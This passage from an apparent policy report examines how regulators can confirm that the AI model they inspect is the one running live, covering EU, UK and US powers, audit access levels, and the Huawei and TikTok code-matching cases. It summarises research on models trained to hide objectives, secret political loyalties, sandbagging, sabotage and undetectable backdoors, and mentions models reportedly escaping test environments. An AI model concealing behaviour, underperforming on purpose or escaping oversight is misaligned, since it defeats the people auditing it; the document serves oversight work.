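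In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. In the same month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to move on from information requests to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. The EU could usefully add a check on whether the model on the servers is the declared one.

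Staffing limits how much the AI Office can inspect. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An earlier report put the number of staff working on AI safety at 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Inspecting one large provider with employee-level access could occupy much of a team that size. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

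Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The dispute concerns "rogue models escaping the testing environment" (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company used only internally had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, which favours OpenAI. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, partly supports her. It excuses purely internal use only where that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others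 and does not affect people's rights in the EU.

If an inspector of public services cannot examine internal models, a provider could answer a question about an unfamiliar set of weights by calling it a research model. The inspector would then have to show that the weights were used to serve the public before examining them.

### Source code of high-risk systems

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules, supervise most of these systems.

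Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's source code if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if they have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. The request must give reasons. A request made before trying those other checks will therefore fail, so an authority that may need the code should record from the start what its other checks could not settle.

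The provision covers source code but doesn't mention weights, which in most AI systems do more than the code to determine an answer. Article 74(12) adds access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data. Annex VII lets the private or public bodies that certify some systems before sale examine the trained model, including its relevant parameters, after they have exhausted other reasonable means. So for some systems a certifier can see the weights before launch, but the authority that handles a complaint afterwards has no express right to see them.

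The authorities also have an older power that may be more useful for matching. The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 lets them buy samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. This seems to allow an official to open an ordinary account with a hosted service and test it as a customer, so that the provider would have no reason to treat the official differently from anyone else. However, the rule was written with physical products in mind, and its application to a chatbot is untested.

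The powers over high-risk systems have little use yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements they enforce. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive purposes and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. Until those dates, an authority can't show that it needs source code to assess conformity with them.

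Even then, the Act will generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An authority may have to show that a running version differs from an older one before it can demand the code that would prove the difference. A pharmacy chatbot that only answers questions about leaflets may not be high-risk, in which case Article 74(13) would not apply to it.

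### The Digital Services Act and X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, and the Commission supervises those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its powers over these platforms are older and broader than its powers over AI models. Under Article 40 it can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, and under Article 67 it can demand information. Article 69 lets officials enter the company's premises, require access to its IT systems and algorithms, question key staff and record their explanations. Under Article 72 the Commission can monitor compliance by ordering access to databases and algorithms, with help from outside experts.

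The fine for a false answer or for obstructing an inspection is up to 1% of turnover, and the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The fine for breaching the DSA's main duties is up to 6% of turnover.

On 17 January 2025 the Commission used several of these powers on X, which it had been investigating since December 2023. It asked X to provide, by 15 February, internal documents on the system that recommends posts and any recent changes to it. It ordered X to keep all internal documents about future changes to its algorithms until the end of the year. It also demanded access to some of X's commercial programming interfaces, so its staff could examine directly how X moderates posts and how accounts go viral.

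This combination suits the matching problem better than anything in the AI Act. The order to keep documents obliges X to keep a record of versions, which an investigator can compare with changes that users noticed. The programming interfaces provide data from the live service. If a document describes a neutral ranking change but the data show one group of accounts suddenly gaining reach on the same day, X needs to explain the discrepancy. X still controls both sources, but the investigator can also compare the data with what ordinary users see.

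The measures did not include an inspection of X's premises, and the Commission did not say that it had matched any code to what was running on X's servers. In January 2026 it extended the investigation to X's switch to ranking with a Grok-based model. The DSA lets the Commission investigate an AI model if the model operates inside a large platform. A chatbot with its own website is harder to cover because it must first qualify as a platform or a search engine.

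### Ofcom's powers in the UK

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Section 100 lets it require a company to hand over information, including information the company must first create. Ofcom can also require the company to let it watch remotely, in real time, while the company's systems and algorithms operate or staff run a test that Ofcom has specified.

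A dishonest company would find a live test harder to fake than a written answer, because staff have to produce a plausible result while Ofcom watches. But Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice of a remote viewing, which is ample time to prepare a demonstration system. Ofcom would have to check that the demonstration matches the public service, perhaps by sending the same inputs from ordinary accounts during the session.

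Ofcom can also commission a report from an outside expert, enter and inspect premises, and carry out audits. Some failures are crimes as well as grounds for fines, and someone who knowingly gives Ofcom false information in reply to a notice can go to prison for up to two years. The company may have to name a senior manager responsible for its reply. Under the AI Act, the Commission can only fine the provider of a general-purpose model, so an employee who helps mislead the Commission risks less.

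This power is again limited to services the Act covers. In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom explained that the Act covers generative AI tools that search several websites, that let users share content or their own chatbots with other users, or that can produce pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things could fall outside the Act. If the pharmacy chain's chatbot did, Ofcom would have no power under the Act to watch it being tested, even if its advice was dangerous.

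### Open-source exemptions and who carries the duties

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans, or come under its transparency rules, which include telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Most chatbots come under the transparency rules, so they are not exempt.

A second exemption, in Article 53(2), covers developers of general-purpose models who publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They need not write the technical documentation that other developers must keep for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic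 risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to get separate permission.

One reason for the exemption is that anyone can examine an open model's weights, but, as DeepSeek's app shows, they may not be able to examine a service that uses them. Article 92 makes no exception for open models, so the AI Office can still ask an open-weight developer for access. American policy is looser. A voluntary framework for government testing before release exempts open-weight models altogether, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, although officials have said they may include these models once they reach the frontier.

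The duties divide when somebody other than the developer runs the model.

| Who runs the model | Who carries the duties for the model | Who carries the duties for the service |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | The developer | The developer |
| Another company, unmodified | The developer | The hosting company |
| Another company, after light fine-tuning | The developer | The hosting company |
| Another company, after very heavy retraining | That company, for its changes | That company |
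| A company whose service uses a model that the developer has barred from the EU | That company | That company |
| A private person at home | The developer | Nobody |

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a model provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that the original training took. If the original training took 9 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning normally uses a tiny fraction of that. The groups that edited the censorship out of R1 changed its behaviour in a way that any user would notice, but a company could offer the edited model to the public and remain far below the threshold.

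Article 92, the strongest access power, binds the provider of the model, which may not be the company running it. Suppose a German company hosts DeepSeek's R1. The AI Office can require DeepSeek to show it R1, which anybody can download, but DeepSeek cannot show what is running on the German company's servers. The German company could, but Article 92 doesn't bind it unless it counts as a model provider. A national authority would have to rely instead on its general market surveillance powers, or on Article 74(13) if the service is high-risk.

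A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider normally has to give it information. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes an exception where the original provider expressly ruled out that change. An authority may then ask the company for documents that the company has no right to obtain from the original provider.

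A person who runs open weights at home for private purposes has no duties as a user under the AI Act, and no AI regulator can inspect their computer. Police who suspected a crime, such as making child abuse images, could inspect it with a warrant. The home user is also the only person who has no problem matching the running model to a known copy, because they can compute the hash of the file their computer loads.

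### Trade secrets, stolen weights and providers abroad

Companies object that code and weights are among their most valuable secrets and that inspectors might leak them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential and to request only data they strictly need. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* repeats the "strictly necessary" limit for requests about model documentation.

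The Implementing Regulation also requires the European Commission to assess an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to the choice. This protects the provider but could also rule out many qualified experts, since few people know how to inspect a frontier model and many of them have worked for the companies that make one.

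Trade secrets could also leak when the Commission brings a case, because an accused provider has a right to see the evidence, which may include another company's documents. Under the regulation, only named outside lawyers and experts can see the unredacted documents, and they may not share the contents with their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. It has used similar arrangements in competition cases for years, so the trade-secret objection supports careful handling more than it supports refusing access.

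Securing weights is a harder problem, because a thief who copies them has the whole model. A regulator that holds a copy must protect it too, and the Commission would be embarrassed if it lost a model after asking companies how they guard against theft. Inspectors can avoid taking a copy by working on the provider's machines, but then the provider controls what they see.

As a compromise between the two, an inspector could compute a hash of the weights on the provider's machine during the audit and take away only the hash. Months later, the inspector could ask for the hash of a file on a live server and compare it with the first. Someone still has to check that the server computes the second hash from the file it is actually using.

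The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This is the EU's legal answer to another objection from providers abroad, that a European authority has no right, or no practical means, to inspect servers in California or Hangzhou. Most foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can address.

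Article 92 obliges the provider to give access but doesn't let officials enter a data centre, and they could hardly force entry to one in another country. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it or keep the model off the European market. In urgent cases it can do so before opening formal proceedings, on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. "We can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a Commission spokesman said in September, as Cornelißen reports. These powers are a serious threat to a company that earns billions in Europe, but much less of one to a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing there. A recall also would not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

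In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer its information requests. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that a British regulator could not impose such demands on an American company. If a service keeps refusing, Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block it.

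## What each level of access lets an inspector find out

Under Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can ask a model's provider for almost any kind of access, so its inspectors have to decide which kinds they need. Deeper access costs more, takes longer, and helps with some questions much more than others. The best kind of access for checking whether two models are the same is not always the best for checking whether a model is safe.

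### Four levels of access

An inspector with only query access can ask the pharmacy's chatbot about doses and count the wrong answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because queries give concrete evidence about the system itself and work regardless of what is inside it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a provider can make this level more useful without revealing the model's internals, such as letting evaluators switch off the filters or try a version of the model that has had no safety training. An inspector who can switch off a filter can tell whether the model or the filter is refusing a question, which an ordinary customer can't.

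Token probabilities let an inspector see rare errors without waiting for them to happen. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose once in 1,000 answers. An inspector who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of catching one. If the service returns probabilities for enough candidates, the inspector may see the wrong number listed at 0.1% in a single reply. Probabilities are also better evidence of which model is running, since a small change to the weights shifts them even when the most likely word stays the same. Providers have a reason to withhold them. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

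With the weights, an inspector can do anything the public can do with an open-weight model: compute a hash, compare a private copy's answers with the live service's, study the internals, or train the model further to see what abilities that brings out. But the inspector can't learn anything from the weights about the pharmacy's system prompt, router or leaflet store.

Training data and internal documents fill some of those gaps. The data show what the model could have learned, and the documents can show which settings the company permits, what its tests found and when it made changes. But this material is the easiest for a provider to falsify or leave out.

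| Access | Does the running version match? | How does the system behave? | A pharmacy fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Statistical evidence, if the inspector has something to compare with | Its answers to the questions asked | Out-of-date doses |
| Queries with probabilities | Stronger evidence from fewer queries | Rare errors as well as common ones | A low-precision copy of the weights |
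| Weights | The exact identity of a file, and a reference copy for outside tests | Private tests, further training and study of the internals | An altered weight file |
| Weights, training data and documents | A list of permitted settings to check against | What the training taught and what the company knew | A routing rule for night-time requests |

None of these levels reliably exposes the private patch that stores conversations, because the company could leave it out of any source code it hands over.

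### The case against black-box audits

In January 2024, nearly all outside audits of leading models relied on queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that queries were not enough. Companies had lobbied against giving auditors more access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim the paper calls unsubstantiated.

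Their main argument was that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs set off, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Auditors who can only send queries also can't examine a model separately from its filters. A developer who learns what the auditors will ask can fix those answers and leave the underlying fault in place.

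With white-box access, meaning full access to the weights and internals, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities that it has but doesn't show. Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access to code, data and documents, which would let auditors trace a problem to the decision that caused it. To reduce the risk of theft, they suggested letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's machines without being able to copy the weights.

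The two 2024 papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls queries a minimum and does not specify when an audit needs more. The debate lacked a trial in which teams with different levels of access audited the same model.

### The search for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a secret aim of getting high scores from the automated graders that rate a model's answers during training, even where the graders were wrong. First they trained it on invented documents describing the graders' supposed faults, such as giving recipes of every kind higher scores if they contained chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those faults, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. They trained it to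 conceal the aim as well.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

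This result fits what Casper and colleagues had argued, but it is weak evidence about the value of access to weights in particular. Only one team had queries alone, so its failure could have been bad luck. The other three received weights and data together, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The data also included documents describing the faults the model was exploiting, which a provider with something to hide would be unlikely to hand over.

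### What later experiments found

Later experiments on more models produced results less favourable to white-box methods. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

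With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that needed access to the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. On the easiest group of models, the internals-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Almost nothing worked well on the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2%.

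The agent often had useful evidence and failed to use it, or followed a false lead from a tool. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same internals. The black-box tools that did best also need more than a customer's account, because most chatbots don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply or drop the chat format. An inspector who asks for query access should ask for these options too.

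Access to training data looks more valuable. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, when these would benefit one politician and the user already held extreme views. The main models did so in about 70% of test conversations designed to trigger this behaviour. Five standard black-box techniques detected the loyalty in 0% of attempts, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When the auditor instead knew the politician but not the trigger, no technique detected it in more than 17% of attempts.

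A language model that read samples of the training data found the planted examples, but it became less precise as their share of the data fell. The lowest share was 3.125%, at which a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 96% chance of including at least one planted example. But the sample has to come from the data the company actually used, and a company that had planted the loyalty could remove those examples before handing the data over.

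Permission to train a model also helps an inspector when the model may be hiding its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave investigators five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. After spending 160 person-hours querying the models and studying their internals, the investigators had classified one of the five correctly and had wrongly accused all three honest models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too. An inspector could therefore use this method to measure what a model can do, but not to prove that it was hiding anything.

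Auditors do better when the model hasn't been trained to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result provides little evidence about audits of a provider that wants to deceive.

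### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) goes further than these experiments by proving that, for some models, no practical tool can find everything. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The model looks accurate in the bank's tests because ordinary applications don't trigger the backdoor.

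The theorem compares an honestly trained model, h, with a backdoored one, h′. Suppose an inspector has a test T that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time,

| Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h′) = 1] | is negligible.

Every feasible test flags the honest model and the backdoored one at almost the same rate, so its result doesn't help tell them apart. The paper proves this for different kinds of inspector under different assumptions. An inspector with unlimited computing time might still be able to distinguish the two models.

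| What the inspector has | Which models | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The full model and its training data | Classifiers trained with a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| The full model and its training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer and random weights in it | Finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, is hard |

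The result for query access is the broadest. An inspector who can only query the models cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, however many queries they make. That guarantee doesn't extend to an inspector who can read the weights, so asking for the weights is still worthwhile. The results for full access rule out a general method that would certify every kind of model as clean. But they cover much simpler models than the ones behind chatbots, so they don't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

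The proofs hold only if their assumptions do, and AI systems attacked some related cryptography in 2026. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which included a new quantum attack on lattices with a particular algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that the company reported no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Other results in the papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest settings of current standards.

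The backdoor theorem relies on lattice problems without that special structure, so it appears to be unaffected. But the four papers may not describe every relevant weakness. Two days after they came out, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency was referring to separate weaknesses found by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

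The signature assumption is safer. Anthropic also described an AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but the theorem needs only one secure scheme, and there are many others. The lattice papers don't address the planted-clique assumption. If any of these assumptions failed, the proof that relies on it would fail too, but inspectors would still have to invent a method for finding the backdoors.

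### Identity is easier to settle than behaviour

An inspector with two weight files can establish within minutes whether they are identical by comparing their hashes, without understanding anything about the model. No comparable test exists for the model's behaviour, so an inspector can study the same files for months, find nothing wrong, and still have missed a hidden loyalty.

In ordinary conversation, the models that Lamerton and Roger trained behaved almost exactly like the originals, and auditors who didn't know whom the models favoured found nothing. An inspector with the hash of the original would have known at once that somebody had altered the file, but not what the alteration did or whether the original had a secret loyalty of its own.

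If the model had a backdoor when the auditor examined it, a perfect match only confirms that the public is using the model with the backdoor. A match is still useful because it lets the inspector apply everything the audit found to the running version. If a researcher later finds a fault in the audited weights, the regulator also knows which services have it.

The weights are therefore the most useful thing to request when checking a model's identity, or at least a hash of them computed under supervision, along with a list of permitted settings. For questions about behaviour, the experiments support asking for flexible queries, permission to train the model, and the training data.

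### Scales of assurance

A report that an auditor "found no problems" means little unless readers know what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Its cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
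|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with probabilities and switchable filters | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the samples |
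| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

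In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Charnock and colleagues propose a simpler scale that ranks only access. Its three levels run from queries with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information. They link these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The code also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. However, the developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation and release a different version from the one tested.

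At AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, auditors largely take the company's word that the model they examined is the one it has deployed. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which they check. They would build a statistical signature of the audited model's behaviour and look for it in the live service. But auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so their check is best at catching mistakes, such as a server that loads an old version. A regulator who suspects a deliberate swap needs the kind of evidence available only at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

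## Tying the inspected code to the deployed program

If an auditor compiles the source code the pharmacy chain handed over and compares the result with the program on the chain's servers, the two will differ because of the private patch that stores conversations.

The British government spent about a decade trying to compare the code it had inspected with the program running on Huawei's telecoms equipment. TikTok offered the United States a version of this check, and gambling inspectors routinely do it on casino floors.

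### The procedure

1. Fix the source. The provider hands over the complete source code, the build scripts, and a list of every tool and outside component with its version. The inspector computes a hash of the whole set, so that nobody can swap a file later.
2. Compile it independently. The inspector builds the program on machines that the provider does not control, preferably with a compiler obtained from somebody else.
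3. Compare hashes. The inspector takes the deployed file from a machine that serves the public, because a copy from the provider's head office may be a different file.
4. Explain every difference. If the hashes differ, the inspector unpacks both programs and compares them piece by piece. Some differences are innocent. For example, providers often add a digital signature after the build, which nobody else can reproduce without their secret key. Any difference that nobody can explain means that the match has failed.
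5. Repeat at every update. A match covers one version, and the next release needs its own.

The compiler matters because it can add code of its own. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that inserted a back door into certain programs and copied this behavior into new versions of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. If an inspector used such a compiler from the provider to build the inspected code, the result would exactly match the deployed program, even though both contained the back door.

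### Why two builds of the same code differ

Many programs fail the third step at first, even when nobody has tampered with them. Compilers commonly write the build time or the source folder's name into the program. Different disks list the same files in different orders, and the build tools may join the parts in whatever order they receive them. Large builds run many jobs at once, and the order in which they finish can affect the result. A newer version of a compiler may translate the same line differently. If two engineers build the same code a second apart and the program records the time, the files may differ by a single character, but their hashes will look unrelated.

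The hashes don't show whether the difference is one harmless character or a back door, so developers who want reproducible builds have to remove the harmless differences. They set the recorded time to a fixed value, sort the files before joining them, use the same folder name everywhere, specify the exact version of every tool, and start each build on a clean machine. Volunteers for Debian, a free operating system, have worked on this since 2013 and made most of its tens of thousands of packages reproducible. Much of the work is tedious rather than difficult, but whoever controls the build has to cooperate.

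### Huawei's equipment in British networks

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government to manage the risks of using Huawei's equipment in British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the government's side of the arrangement. An Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on HCSEC every year, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked that HCSEC could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. HCSEC had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020.

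The centre first tried to match source code to a product in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code, covering the features that British operators had bought. Nobody could have rebuilt the deployed programs from that code. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the full code and the build environments, and to make a match possible for every product. The full code appears to have arrived from 2017.

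To achieve what the Board called binary equivalence, the centre had to compile a program equivalent to Huawei's official release, though not necessarily identical to it, and explain the differences. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had matched one product, which sits at the operator's end of a broadband connection. British operators could not install the matched version because it depended on other software versions that their networks could not supply. Huawei had delivered three more products for the trial, but the centre had not finished validating them. The Board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code examined in Banbury was "precisely that used to build the binaries" in British networks.

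The centre traced the problem to the way Huawei built its software. Build machines still held source code and leftover files from earlier jobs. Many tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some gave different results from the same input. Components with the same version number contained significantly different code. One version of the software for a 4G base station included 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release cut this to six copies but still contained fragments of ten versions.

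When the NCSC visited Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components such as OpenSSL, with some evidence that its teams followed it. The NCSC then chose OpenSSL as a test case and had specific searches run on Huawei's live development database. The searches showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known security holes. An inspector of an AI company could do the same with little effort, by listening to the company's presentation and then choosing one component on the spot to trace through its records.

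The 2020 report, which covers 2019, records matches for eight product builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) gives the same number for 2020 but does not specify whether they were the same eight. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019, so the matches covered a minority of what it examined. Huawei also committed to binary equivalence for the official releases of all carrier products (equipment for network operators) that it sold in Britain from December 2020.

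The NCSC doubted that this would last. Huawei was still producing the matches as a special project for Britain, although its ordinary build process should have produced them automatically. Huawei also kept several versions of the same product in use, so in 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. It had no evidence that other countries used the same software, so it could not rely on anyone else's analysis.

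In both 2019 and 2020 the Board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. Matching more programs to their source code would not have been enough to change this. The Board pointed out that such a link does not guarantee that a program is well made or secure, and the centre kept finding serious faults. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. In 2020 Huawei made the expected progress on matching, but the Board still found no overall improvement towards the software quality the NCSC expected.

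The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. But carelessness on this scale would also help a dishonest company escape notice, because a mismatch between the inspected code and the deployed program isn't suspicious when the two hardly ever match. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a provider that could not rebuild its own serving program.

The matches also came late. In July 2020, after new American sanctions, the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC was concerned that the sanctions would prevent it and the centre from providing enough assurance about some new products.

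### TikTok's code and Oracle

TikTok's proposal to the United States was stronger on paper. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app, through its owner ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. TikTok responded with Project Texas, under which the American software company Oracle would inspect the source code, compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. If the inspector compiles the program that people install, nobody has to compare it with another copy. The plan also included an independent board, storage of user data in the United States, and access to the code for American officials (Fortune, 2026).

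It is less clear how much of this happened. According to ComplexDiscovery, TikTok gave Oracle and independent inspectors about two years of access to source code and production systems so that they could verify that the reviewed code was the deployed code. That is the right check, but ComplexDiscovery doesn't report what the inspectors found. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute that is critical of the later deal, reports that efforts to audit the app for security holes stalled because there was so much code. Senator Edward Markey's *Letter to TikTok USDS* (2026) cites a 2024 court declaration in which a Justice Department official said that the code ran to two billion lines and that Oracle estimated it would take three years to review. Oracle would have had to review about 1.8 million lines a day, even if TikTok had changed nothing in the meantime.

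The size of the code makes it hard to read, but is less of an obstacle to matching it to the deployed program. Computers can compile two billion lines and compare the result even if nobody has finished reading them, but the inspector would then know only that Americans were using that code, not everything it could do. The same official argued that even a finished review could not establish that TikTok would use its features for "benign commercial ends, not malicious ones".

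Project Texas did not satisfy Congress, which passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the business, with ByteDance keeping 19.9% and Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX taking 15% each. In its announcement, published on Silver Lake's website, the venture promises to review and validate source code continuously with Oracle's help, and to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data. ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture and, according to FDD, keeps control of the source code.

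In May 2026 Markey asked the venture whether it had finished reviewing the code it received from ByteDance. He also described how ByteDance could get around the review by hiding a malicious change in an urgent security patch. The venture would then have to either leave its users exposed or release code it had not properly checked. In *Letter to Oracle on TikTok USDS* (2026), he asked whether Oracle's own employees would read any code, and complained that the company had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings.

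By then the administration had already accepted the arrangement. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), issued in July, records the Justice Department's advice from February and March that the ban on TikTok on government devices no longer covered the American version. Much of the opinion's reasoning concerns ownership. On the software, it relies on a letter from the venture's general counsel, who wrote that the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. The opinion's opening summary treats that work as finished, saying that the venture "has revised" the algorithm. In August the White House budget director lifted the ban (Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*). The letter may be accurate, but independent compilation was supposed to mean that the government didn't have to rely on a company's word.

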